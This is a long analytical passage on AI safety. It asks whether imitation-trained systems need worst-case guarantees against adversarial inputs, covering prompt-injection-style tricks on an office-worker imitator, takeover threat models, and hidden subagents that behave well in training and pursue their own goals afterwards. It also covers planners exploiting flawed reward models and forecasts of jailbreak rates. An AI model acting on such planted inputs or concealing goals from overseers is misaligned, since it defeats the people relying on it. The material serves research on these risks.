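These results make the premise very plausible for systems like today's, but they do not show that departures are unavoidable. The argument also requires a dangerous departure, and many are as harmless as gibberish. Shlegeris points out that training is not a search for dangerous models, so what matters is how common they are among the models it might produce. If one trained imitator in a thousand had a dangerous departure, a developer would have a 99.9 per cent chance of training one that did not.

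### Who or what finds the departure

Davis also wrote a dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia. Doomimir claims that whatever function training finds will have squiggles "which kill you when optimized over by a powerful AGI". An AGI (artificial general intelligence) can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

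For example, a planner might generate a billion plans, use a learned model of human approval to rate them, and carry out the highest-rated one. If the model rates one bad plan in a billion above every good plan, there is a fair chance that the planner will carry out a bad plan. This can happen even if nobody intends it, because a search for high ratings also finds plans that the model overrates.

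Simplicia replies that Doomimir is making an empirical claim about how brittle learned solutions are, and she offers evidence against it. The programs word2vec and FastText represent words as lists of numbers. They have different code and learned from different data, and their lists look unrelated. But if we describe each word by its similarity to a few shared reference words, the two sets of descriptions look extremely alike. The statistics of English seem to have been enough to determine the result. Doomimir answers that the danger of intelligence lies in its search for new behaviour, so learning complex behaviour on the training data was never the problem.

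Simplicia's example shows that training can reach nearly the same solution from different starting points. But networks that agree on ordinary inputs can still make the same errors on unusual ones, as when several of them misclassify the same altered picture.

A pure imitator does not rate a billion plans, so Doomimir's version of the premise applies only if the imitator is part of some larger system that searches, or if an opponent such as the thief does the searching. (Whether an imitator of a person with goals might search for bad inputs itself is a separate dispute.)

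An opponent may not need a copy of the imitator. Pictures that fool one network often fool others, so the thief could try training his own imitator on recordings from a similar office, finding a message that works on it, and sending that message to the real imitator. Keeping the real imitator's parameters secret would make this harder but not impossible.

The worst case matters here because somebody is optimizing against the system. This opponent is looking for dangerous inputs, so it doesn't help that they are a tiny share of all inputs. According to Shlegeris, a good objection has to show either that nobody is selecting bad options, or that such options don't exist or are too hard to find. For example, if an imitator has the same tiny chance of failing on every input, an opponent gains nothing by choosing among inputs. He also can't cause a failure if every failure lies behind a logic puzzle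 that nobody can solve.

Someone can also want a guarantee for every input without believing that anyone is looking for the bad ones. Cryptographers design codes by assuming that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a code that survives such an eavesdropper also works in easier cases.

Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to focus on cases in which they do. The cryptographers' reason concerns only where to focus. It is a good reason to research worst-case guarantees, but not evidence that an imitator without such a guarantee will receive an input that makes it fail.

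### When one failure is enough

A few decisions don't matter much in a low-stakes setting, because people can notice mistakes and correct the system before the damage adds up, but in a high-stakes setting a single decision can do damage that later corrections can't repair.

Suppose the bank lets the office-worker imitator pay out at most £500 a day, and the company retrains it every night on the day's mistakes. If each trick works for only one day, a thief with M tricks can steal at most M × £500. As long as M is not too large, the company can tolerate this loss and does not need a guarantee for every input. The size of M depends on how much learning about one trick helps the imitator resist the next.

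In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that ordinary training seems good enough for such settings. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, and its developers retrain it on the new inputs. He thought the evidence so far was consistent with a regret bound, a limit on the total shortfall over time compared with the best available model.

If the bank removes the daily limit, one payment can bankrupt the company, and retraining the imitator that night will not reverse the bankruptcy. A failure can also be irreversible because the system dismantles the mechanism people were relying on to correct it, which Christiano thought was the harder problem.

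He developed this point in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, where he compared AI systems to employees doing delegated work. If they failed, they might take over the machinery that people would have used to delegate the work to someone else, rather than just embezzle a little money. Once there are 100 billion such employees, who together are much more powerful than humans, people may not be able to reverse the change. Speed can have a similar effect, because nobody has time to retrain a million copies of the office-worker imitator if they all fail on the same notice in the same minute.

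One remedy is to divide a big decision into smaller ones, so that no single failure matters much. Suppose three copies of the imitator must approve every large payment, and each wrongly approves one bad payment in a thousand. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion bad payments. But a message that fools one copy will probably fool the other two. A participant in the 2018 exchange raised this objection to having AI systems vote, since their errors are likely to be correlated. Three differently trained systems would be safer than three copies, but they would probably still fail together more than once in a billion bad payments, given how often one altered picture fools several networks.

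Even in a high-stakes setting, most departures would not be catastrophic. Taking control of the world would require a long series of competent actions, and it's not obvious why one strange message would cause an imitation of an office worker to produce them. But where a single click can do enormous harm, the imitator doesn't need a plan of its own, because a thief with a plan only has to get it to click. So whether one departure is enough to cause a catastrophe depends on what people have given the imitator the power to do, as well as on how well it imitates.

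Christiano's hope relied on this difference between a departure and a catastrophe. He wanted a model that never fails catastrophically on any input, even if it makes plenty of ordinary mistakes. This may be easier than exact imitation, because the system can stay well away from anything irreversible. One critic doubted that this would work for ambitious tasks, because an AI helping to prevent nuclear war cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate part of its job. The approach should work better for the office worker, who can usually ask her boss before doing anything she cannot undo.

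The relevant reason on Shlegeris's list is that any one of many unlikely things can ruin a plan. He gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data in order to poison it. He doesn't think this is very likely, but he thinks there are probably 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10 per cent. This is a strong argument for precautions if each scenario would be fatal, but a much weaker one if people could recover from any of them.

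### Whether the human would have been safe

Because the human-level ceiling is a relative claim, the argument also depends on how safe humans are on chosen inputs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, argues that humans have many unsafe inputs. Like machine-learning systems, human minds were not designed with much foresight and work best in familiar conditions. Dai came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, and that many of the inputs around it lead to bad behaviour. He suggested that we could see cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as cases in which some people exploited the unsafe inputs of others.

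Another participant in the discussion replied that people can stop and think. Their quick judgements may be badly wrong in a strange environment, but they can use explicit reasoning to recognise that something is odd, and such reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that people can check their intuition and reasoning against each other, and that they feel confused when the two conflict. He thought this often protects people from other people, but doubted that it would protect them from a much more powerful search.

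Gaziv and colleagues' results support Dai's claim for quick judgements. But their participants saw each picture only briefly and had to choose one of nine animals, even if what they saw looked wrong. Persuasion experiments come closer to testing considered decisions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

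Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed the position they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also very bad at noticing false claims, which were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

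In the fourth experiment, an AI or a professional fundraiser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p. Most of the effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the request for donations, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new decision about giving.

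The experiments show that human behaviour depends on who supplies the inputs. By writing more and faster than any person, an AI can get responses that human persuaders get less often. The historical record that supports the ceiling argument contains very few inputs of that kind, so it is weak evidence of how people, or perfect imitations of them, would respond. The result at human speed also suggests that limits on whoever supplies the inputs can protect the recipient. The experiments do not show that an AI could talk a careful person into doing something terrible, since participants changed their opinion of a policy or gave away a few pence, and had little reason to resist either.

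Yudkowsky has written that an exact imitation of a human would have the same alignment properties as that human. If Dai is right, both would behave unsafely on a great many inputs, which makes a guarantee relative to the human easier to meet but less valuable.

In practice, even a perfect imitator could be easier to trick than the office worker. Suppose she would fall for one in ten thousand of the letters a con man might write. If he tries them on her, she may get suspicious and call the police after five, so his chance of success is about one in 2,000. If he has a copy of the imitator, he can try all ten thousand letters on it, resetting it after each one, and then send the letter that worked. He gets the money even though the worst-case relative guarantee holds, since the imitator responds to every letter exactly as she would.

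That letter would also work on the worker herself. Gaziv and colleagues similarly searched a network that resembled human vision and found pictures that fooled people. A more accurate imitator would be a better tool for finding inputs that are dangerous to humans.

A relative guarantee becomes an absolute one only if the human is safe on the inputs that actually arrive, which is least certain when someone has chosen those inputs. None of Shlegeris's reasons for pessimism supports this optimistic assumption. Anyone who expects a powerful search for inputs that make the imitator unsafe should also expect one for inputs that make the human unsafe.

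### Errors as evidence of what the system learned

Davis thinks adversarial errors matter even if nobody will ever attack the system. Designers may believe they have taught a network to recognize birds when it has learned to recognize a strange set of pictures that excludes some obvious birds and includes obvious non-birds. The errors would then show that the designers don't understand what they have built. This argument doesn't require anyone to find a dangerous input after deployment, or the human to be safe on it.

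Suppose every genuine invoice in the office recording has the same line of small print at the bottom, because all the suppliers use the same accounting software. The worker never looks at the line, but the imitator learns to pay any document that has it. A researcher searching for errors finds that the imitator will pay a lunch menu with the line added. Perhaps nobody will ever send such a menu, but the error shows that the imitator is using the wrong rule. When the software company changes the small print, the imitator will stop paying genuine invoices, even though nobody is attacking it.

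In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia mentions a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program could still run to the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to teach it the correct rule. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted this particular failure in advance. Searching for errors before deployment is one way to find such failures while they are still easy to fix.

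An adversarial error doesn't always mean that a system will fail in ordinary use. One network trained on spheres had learned hundreds of wrong coefficients but would almost never have made a mistake on a random point. An error is informative about natural inputs if an ordinary change in the world could make the system's learned rule and the human's rule give different answers. Whether that could happen depends on what an indifferent training process tends to produce, and developers can investigate it by testing for such changes.

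A reader of Davis's essay argued that some errors near chosen inputs are inevitable because many real categories have extremely intricate boundaries. For example, a tiny change to a business plan can occasionally decide whether the business succeeds. Another reader replied that there is still a fact about which plans succeed, so failing to learn it is a limitation of the learning method. The difficulty is smaller for an imitator, because it only has to predict what the worker would do with the plan, and she can't see those intricate boundaries either.

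Imitators may also learn more human-like rules than ordinary classifiers do. When shape and surface texture point to different answers, people nearly always go by shape, while many image classifiers rely much more on texture. Another dialogue, *the standard analogy*, notes that generative models, which learn to produce data instead of only labelling it, show a human-like preference for shape when used as classifiers. Since an imitator is a generative model of human behaviour, this is some reason not to assume that it will have all the faults of an image classifier. But a model's preference for shape on unusual pictures does not show how it would respond to a picture built to fool it.

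## The argument that natural inputs are enough

Someone can accept that a trained imitator will behave strangely on some inputs and still think it is safe. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this view of AI systems in general, arguing that a system with alien motives can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. He takes "alien" to mean that the system will do odd things in some unfamiliar situations. For a catastrophe, those situations also have to come up, and the odd behaviour has to be catastrophic. He compares such systems to image classifiers, which people can trick into calling a gorilla a school bus but which do decently on most new pictures.

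Defenders of imitators can doubt both steps. A pure imitator has no part that searches for situations in which it fails, and training pushes it towards human behaviour. When it does fail, most of what it might do would not help it take over the world. If all of this is right, an average-case guarantee on natural inputs may be enough.

### Where pressure on the inputs would come from

In 2023, a participant in an online discussion asked why a powerful AI's safety should have to withstand an adversary. ChatGPT's clearly had to, since some of its 100 million users were deliberately trying to break it, but the participant couldn't see who would attack an AI that didn't serve the public. The participant also argued that if the AI itself was trying to break its safety properties, its designers had already made a massive mistake somewhere else.

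A second participant answered that the adversary is the agent's own planning, and described an agent made of three networks. One predicts how the world will respond to actions, one suggests promising actions, and one rates the outcomes. The agent searches through many possible futures and takes the action that leads to the highest-rated one. If its designers want diamonds, but the rating network rates an easily made fake, a "liemond", as highly as a diamond, the search will choose plans that make liemonds because the agent can make far more of them. The agent would do this without malice and without detecting any error.

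The same participant thought predictors were different. Language models have no planning module, they argued, so OpenAI needs robustness only because the public can send adversarial inputs. The participant described DeepMind's Gato as another pure predictor of human actions, and would trust it "so long as nobody is going to be giving it adversarial inputs".

Some arithmetic shows why planning makes such a difference. One agent in the discussion chooses among histories h, each a whole course of events including the agent's own action, with probability

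P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T).

Here U is the agent's rating of a history, and T is a small number that sets how strongly the agent favours high ratings. Suppose a trillion ordinary histories each have a rating of 0, and the agent wrongly gives one bad history a rating of 30T. Since exp(30) is about 10¹³, the agent chooses the bad history about 91 per cent of the time. Testing U on randomly chosen histories would almost never reveal the error, because only about one history in a trillion has the wrong rating.

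A language model also uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities, so an equally large error in one of its scores would do as much damage. But training would penalise the error. If the office-worker imitator gave a probability of 91 per cent to something inhuman in a recorded situation, at most 9 per cent would be left for what the worker actually did, so the log loss would be at least about 3.5 bits, even if nobody ever tried the inhuman action. A low loss therefore limits such errors on natural inputs, whereas accurate ratings of ordinary plans don't limit how bad a planner's highest-rated plan can be.

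A third participant thought that even planners need not exploit their own flaws. People build on methods that have worked before, rather than searching every conceivable plan for the one that feels best. They also deliberately avoid some methods, such as paying someone to write the most convincing plan possible. If training rewarded an agent for getting diamonds, the agent would learn to want diamonds and to find out how people make them or where to buy them. To make liemonds, it would have to ask quite different questions, and nothing in its past gives it a reason to. It would accept a liemond if handed one, but it wouldn't go looking for one.

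The second participant replied that a clever agent has ideas its training never rewarded. Someone who values saving lives may decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later. In evolutionary terms this is a very weird hack, because the uploaded people have no genes. Closing off some lines of thought might cut the needles in the haystack from a thousand to five, but the optimizer would still be searching for them. The two never settled the matter, but they agreed that an agent that chooses by the formula above needs ratings without exploitable flaws. The third participant doubted that anyone could build a capable agent that way.

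The case for imitators doesn't depend on who was right about planners, as long as the imitator doesn't contain the dangerous kind of planner. Another participant observed that ChatGPT had many known "breaks", but nothing in it was steering towards them, so they mostly didn't affect people who weren't trying to break it. Similarly, the office-worker imitator has no tendency to seek out the thief's message.

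### What training rewards

Many plans for AI safety use a helper system to train or check the main one, for example by scoring its answers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares training methods by how able the main system would be to exploit flaws in the helper, and how much incentive it would have to do so. The researchers assumed the helper would have flaws because their best guess was that a moderately resourced adversary could exploit any system of the time that did a non-trivial task.

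| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation amplified by letting the imitator consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for auditing a system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

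If a system's reward comes from a helper's score, training pushes the system to raise that score, which it can do by fooling the helper. Imitation training only pushes the system to match recorded behaviour. The nearest equivalent to fooling the helper is fitting the particular recording too closely, which the researchers call relatively benign.

These ratings are subjective, and they cover only cases where a main system exploits its helper, whereas the thief exploits the main system. The researchers worried less about exploitation of the main system, especially if it could improve itself and repair its own flaws. That reassurance doesn't apply to an imitator whose developers have frozen its parameters.

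The low incentive also depends on training from a fixed recording. One reader asked whether an imitator might install surveillance, or make people more predictable, so that it could imitate them better later. A reply pointed out that behaviour cloning would penalize this, because people don't do it and the imitator can't change existing recordings. But if the developers rewarded the office-worker imitator for choosing whatever the worker would choose in the same situation at that moment, it could get more reward by making her days monotonous. Such training is reinforcement learning, even though its stated aim is imitation.

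Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues more generally that the laws governing training, unlike an opponent in computer security, don't reason about how to defeat researchers. He accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. But he treats whether training produces one as a question about how systems generalize, and he believes researchers have made enormous progress on that question. In one of his examples, language models trained on enough text learn grammatical rules from a limited set of examples, while those trained on less learn shortcuts.

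A critic agreed that training has no intent to trick anyone, but described it as a search for any program that does well on the chosen data and loss function. The critic thought most choices of data and loss function would lead to a misaligned AI, so developers should choose them as carefully as if they faced an adversary.

Pope's point gives some support for an average-case guarantee. Training isn't adversarial, so it doesn't place an imitator's errors where they would do the most harm, and natural inputs should meet those errors only at the average rate. But the errors in the networks trained on spheres also came from non-adversarial training, and a search found them easily. Pope's point is therefore little evidence about how an imitator would perform if an adversary chose its inputs after training.

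### Searchers outside the imitator and inside it

Even if a pure imitator does no searching, it may be part of a larger system that does. Cohen and colleagues found that the usual penalty for straying from a purely predictive model does not reliably control a reinforcement learner when that model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy. The learner has an incentive to find bad behaviour that the predictor fails to rule out, even though the predictor itself does not search for it.

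An imitator might also contain a searcher because the demonstrator plans. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raised this possibility in 2019. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a model that imitates them well should learn a similar planning process, but probably not an identical one. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan with no such limit. Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters, and noted that mistakes in imitating a human may be relatively harmless.

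An imitator that faithfully copies the worker's planning wouldn't undermine an average-case guarantee. The recording already contains the messages and screens that her plans lead to, so these count as natural inputs. An imitator that plans as she does will tend to end up in the same situations.

Cohen and Hutter argue that training would also correct an unfaithful copy. No human has ever planned optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of reaching a goal. Even people who agonize for hours over the wording of a paper behave in ways that are easy to distinguish from optimal planning. If the worker goes home at half past five although staying would bring her some distant advantage, her leaving is evidence against a version of her that plans without a time limit. They also think it would be "curiously cumbersome" for a model to predict human planning in most contexts and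 optimal planning in a few special ones.

This reply works well for differences that show up in the recording. But if two planners would act alike on every recorded day, only a preference for simple explanations can distinguish them, and training doesn't always find the simple explanation. For example, one of the networks trained on spheres learned hundreds of wrong coefficients for a task that a one-line rule solves.

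Another worry is that an imitator able to plan might form plans of its own. Yudkowsky argues that a system that can simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. To predict how the worker will order a printer, the imitator might run such a routine over the emails she could send. The result is numbers in memory that help with the prediction. For the routine to be dangerous, something would also have to carry out its plans in the real world, and Cohen and Hutter see no argument that anything would.

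They also consider a hidden subagent that imitates well during training, so that training doesn't change it, and pursues its own goal after release. During training, its only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. They remark that a rock could do that, so they expect training to replace the subagent with something simpler. They hedge this argument because it depends on how the network is built.

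If such a subagent survived, it could fail on ordinary messages once it recognized that training was over. That would break even an average-case guarantee, provided the guarantee covered the inputs the imitator receives in use. This possibility is therefore no reason to prefer a worst-case guarantee to an average-case one, though it does give reason to doubt that good performance on recorded inputs establishes either.

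### A safe target, and a prompt that opens a story

Cohen and Hutter argue that the burden of proof should shift because training has a safe target, which is to make the imitator indistinguishable from humans. But training moves the imitator towards that target only in recorded situations. Generalization extends this effect to similar situations, though it may not extend it to the thief's corrupted file.

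The errors that searches have found in trained systems are enough evidence for an objector to claim that some chosen input will push today's kind of system out of the human range. An objector would have to show much more to claim that the result will be human extinction.

Cohen and Hutter consider a deliberately chosen input once, when they answer an argument they draw from a 2022 story by the writer Gwern Branwen. As they reconstruct it, an imitator of human text comes to believe that its recent actions are part of the origin story of a superintelligent AI. It then acts as it expects the story to continue, taking control of humanity and causing human extinction. They think this is unlikely by default, because the imitator's data come from humans on Earth, and that explains the data better than the story does. But they accept that someone could deliberately cause it by writing the start of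 such a story, and they mention ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone told to destroy humanity.

They answer that the imitator would be imitating a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. The author can at best outline the superintelligence's strategy. If you wrote such a story in a document, your character would not take over the real world, even if its actions were connected to the internet as you typed. They say the same is true of an imitator imitating you.

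Cohen and Hutter claim that no human would follow x, the prompt that opens the story, with a working plan, and conclude that the imitator won't either. This follows only if u(x), the imitator's probability of leaving the human range on x, is small. Their answer assumes that it is, but the objector doubts this because somebody has selected x for its effect on the imitator.

For a typical story prompt, this assumption may be reasonable. Suppose the imitator learned from internet text, its average failure rate on natural inputs is 10⁻⁹, and one such input in ten million opens a story about a superintelligence. Choosing only from these openings, at random, amounts to about 23 bits of selection, so the average failure rate on them is at most one in a hundred. The true rate is probably far lower, since the imitator has learned from many such stories. But someone with a copy of the imitator could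 search for one particular opening, such as a normal first paragraph followed by a string of symbols that no author would type. That could easily amount to more than a hundred bits of selection, and we could then no longer infer what the imitator will write from the limits of human authors.

Even perfect imitation of an author wouldn't make these prompts harmless. Few authors, if any, could plan the conquest of the world, but many could write a convincing letter from a chief executive asking for an urgent payment. The letter does no damage in a novel, but an imitator that responds as though it were writing a novel, while its words go out as real emails, might send it to a real accounts department. A decent author who knew where the words were going would stop. Cohen and Hutter's answer concerns only extinction, so this example doesn't refute it, but it shows that the answer cannot support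 a general limit on harm.

### Failure without competence

Part of their answer does not depend on faithful imitation. Working plans for taking over the world are very hard to produce, and an imitator doesn't gain the ability to produce one just because it has stopped behaving like a human. Most departures from the human range are closer to gibberish than to exceptional ability. Suppose a plan takes 20 steps, with one right choice out of 100 at each. A system that chooses at random will succeed, on average, once in 10⁴⁰ attempts.

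However, the errors of trained systems are not random. The program that learned to run to the right-hand end of a video-game level still ran there skilfully when the coin was somewhere else. A classifier that misreads an altered picture confidently names a real category. An imitator's skills are largely human, so many of its errors will probably be competent human actions that the demonstrator wouldn't take in that situation. The thief's message causes an error of this kind. The worker opens the banking page and pays invoices every week, so the imitator can empty the company's account without any ability beyond hers, and the loss occurs even though the ceiling on capability holds.

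Some chosen inputs contain the dangerous plan. If the thief writes out an elaborate fraud step by step and the imitator follows his instructions, the competence is his. But he could not have carried out the fraud alone, because he had no access to the account. The imitator gives him that access, and if a million companies use copies of it, he could gain access at every one of them. In this case, how clever the imitator's behaviour can be depends on who wrote the input. The limit is still human if a human criminal wrote it, but a much more capable AI could supply a much better plan.

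The rarity of competent errors still protects against harm when inputs are natural. Suppose only one in a thousand departures from the human range is both competent and harmful. If a million copies together depart from that range about once a day, they would do something competent and harmful about once every three years. That rate may be tolerable if the harm is a stolen bank balance.

The protection is much weaker against someone who chooses the inputs. A thief can reject every input that produces gibberish and keep searching. If the failures lie on a few inputs, making the imitator fail in a competent and harmful way every time takes about 40 bits of selection, compared with 30 for failures of any kind. The extra ten bits hardly matter if his search already reaches inputs that would take a hundred bits of selection.

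### What a predictor may know

The point about competence also assumes that the imitator has no great abilities beyond those of the people it copies. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that the task of predicting text does not limit a system to human intelligence. Suppose a page on the internet lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a system that predicts them from the product has to factor it, which is so hard for large numbers that much encryption relies on that difficulty. Similarly, the results section of a scientific paper records the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted.

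Yudkowsky's simplest example is a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". The speaker can say anything, but a predictor has to work out what this speaker will say. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that could hear the first three words, read the speaker's social media history and give "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. A predictor with no idea might spread its probability evenly over 100,000 possible words. Its log loss on "mongo" would be about 16.6 bits, against 2.3 for the mind Yudkowsky imagines. So training continues to reward better prediction long after the predictor has matched an ordinary human. Yudkowsky said that the models of 2023 were not at that level.

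One commenter objected that the essay shows only that the training task is prediction, while its title makes a claim about the trained systems. Another accepted that the task rewards improvement beyond human ability, but rejected Yudkowsky's claim that it is "harder than being an actual human". People also face tasks with no upper limit, such as predicting what their own eyes will see next, and no one concludes that people are superhuman. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant only that the task is harder than performing it at a human level. On this reading, training allows and rewards superhuman knowledge but does not guarantee it.

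An imitator that predicts accurately on natural inputs mostly won't show its extra knowledge or ability. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which errors they will make. When she plays that person, she makes the same errors, though she is less error-prone herself. An imitator that understood the office worker this well would still misfile the invoices that the worker misfiles.

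The list of primes is an exception. Wherever a large product appears in such a list, the human text continues with its factors, so an ideal imitator would write the factors. That response is within the human range for the input because the writer chose the primes first, but nobody who saw only the product could produce it. The office recording may contain milder cases. Suppose the worker types a price that her boss has just told her over the phone. If scattered clues in earlier emails determine the price, an ideal imitator could work it out from them, even if she could not. In both cases the imitator exceeds human ability while staying within the human range, so even a worst-case guarantee relative to the demonstrator would not rule this out.

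The evidence from pure imitators so far suggests modest gains. The chess model, for example, outplayed everyone it had learned from, mostly by avoiding their blunders. Two studies from 2026 also suggest modest gains, although both used models with reward training. In one, the AI systems out-argued elite debaters mainly because they supplied more information. In the other, the model trained on people's phone use did not come close to predicting "mongo".

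If imitators come to know much more than any one person, someone could write inputs to extract that knowledge. A thief who wanted to break a bank's encryption could add the number it relies on to a list of numbers and their factors, then let the imitator fill in the missing factors. He could try thousands of versions of the list, because he can check each answer by multiplying. He could also test whether suggested code breaks into a computer. But he can't test a plan for taking over the world on a copy of the imitator, and if he couldn't write such a plan himself, he may not recognize one that would work. Chosen inputs are therefore more likely to extract superhuman answers that are easy to check than superhuman plans for conquest.

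## Inputs from users and from the environment

The guarantee an imitator needs depends on what whoever supplies its inputs wants, how many inputs they can test, and how much they learn from each one. A thief with his own copy of the imitator can test as many messages as he likes. Someone who can only write to the company's inbox learns much less from each attempt, and an ordinary customer isn't trying to get the imitator past the human-level ceiling.

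| Input supplier | Aim | Search | Feedback | Guarantee needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | Help with their own work | Almost none | Replies to their own requests | Average-case, strict enough for the volume |
| Users trying to break the system | A response the developer wants to prevent | As many attempts as they can afford | Every reply | Limited-search |
| An environment that has changed since training | None | None | None | Average-case, on the new inputs |
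| An environment that adapts to the system | Many small private aims | Slow trial and error | Which messages got results | Bounded-selection |
| Authors of planted text | A harmful action | As many texts as they can place | Often only whether it worked | Limited-search, or close to worst-case if they have a copy |

### Ordinary users in large numbers

Most people who use an AI system do not look for inputs that make it fail. At most, they ask again until they like the reply. Picking the best of four replies applies no more than two bits of selection. An average-case guarantee covers these users if it is strict enough for the number of inputs they send.

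Jones, Tong and colleagues wrote in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that deployed language models process billions of queries a day, while evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands. At two billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per query would happen about twice a day, and a test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss it.

Testers can't easily close this gap by running more samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produced a harmful output only after being run 10,000 or more times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain repeated sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

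### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. For each test query, they estimated the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows some unwanted behaviour. This is like u(x), except that they defined the behaviour in absolute terms, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, rather than by comparison with a human. A query that the model has refused every time so far may still have an elicitation probability of one in ten thousand, so researchers can learn about risk from a test before anything has gone wrong.

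They forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries above some threshold, which is what a most-inputs guarantee limits. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the pattern known as Gumbel. They turned each elicitation probability p into a score,

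ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then in a Gumbel tail

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This is a straight line, and the researchers fitted it to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solved for ψ, which gives −(ln n + b)/a. The line extends to values of n far larger than the test.

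Suppose the worst of 100 queries elicits a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 elicits it with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a Gumbel tail it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 100,000 queries should then elicit the behaviour about one time in 60. If the pattern continued to a billion queries, the worst would elicit it 45 per cent of the time.

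To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the results on larger samples. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of worst-query risk, 72 per cent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

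Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller test on whole responses, the forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about when the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half. The researchers also tested inputs that weren't attacks, using 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model jobs in areas such as sales and medicine. They forecast the highest probability that the model would choose a misaligned option, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. On average, the forecasts were off by 0.05.

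These results support using small tests to predict rare failures, but only if the risk rises smoothly towards the worst queries. The method would not work for Imitator B, which always fails on one particular billionth of inputs and never on the rest, because every query in a test of ordinary size would almost certainly have an elicitation probability of zero, leaving no line to fit. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. Their largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand queries to a billion covers six. They also assumed that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test, and did not study adversaries who adapt to the model.

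### Users who adapt to the answers

A user who wants a forbidden response can revise each message in light of the last refusal. Developers and independent institutes have measured how often this works on deployed models. Those models have reward training and safeguards that a pure imitator lacks, so the results are only a rough guide to how an imitator would respond.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99 per cent of attacks in which a user tried to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05 per cent of such attacks. If every attempt on Astra had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of success, someone who made 10,000 attempts would probably succeed at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because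 a user who learns from the replies has a better chance than this calculation implies, and one who repeats a bad idea has a worse chance. In a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI therefore reports results by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes only if it withstands all of them.

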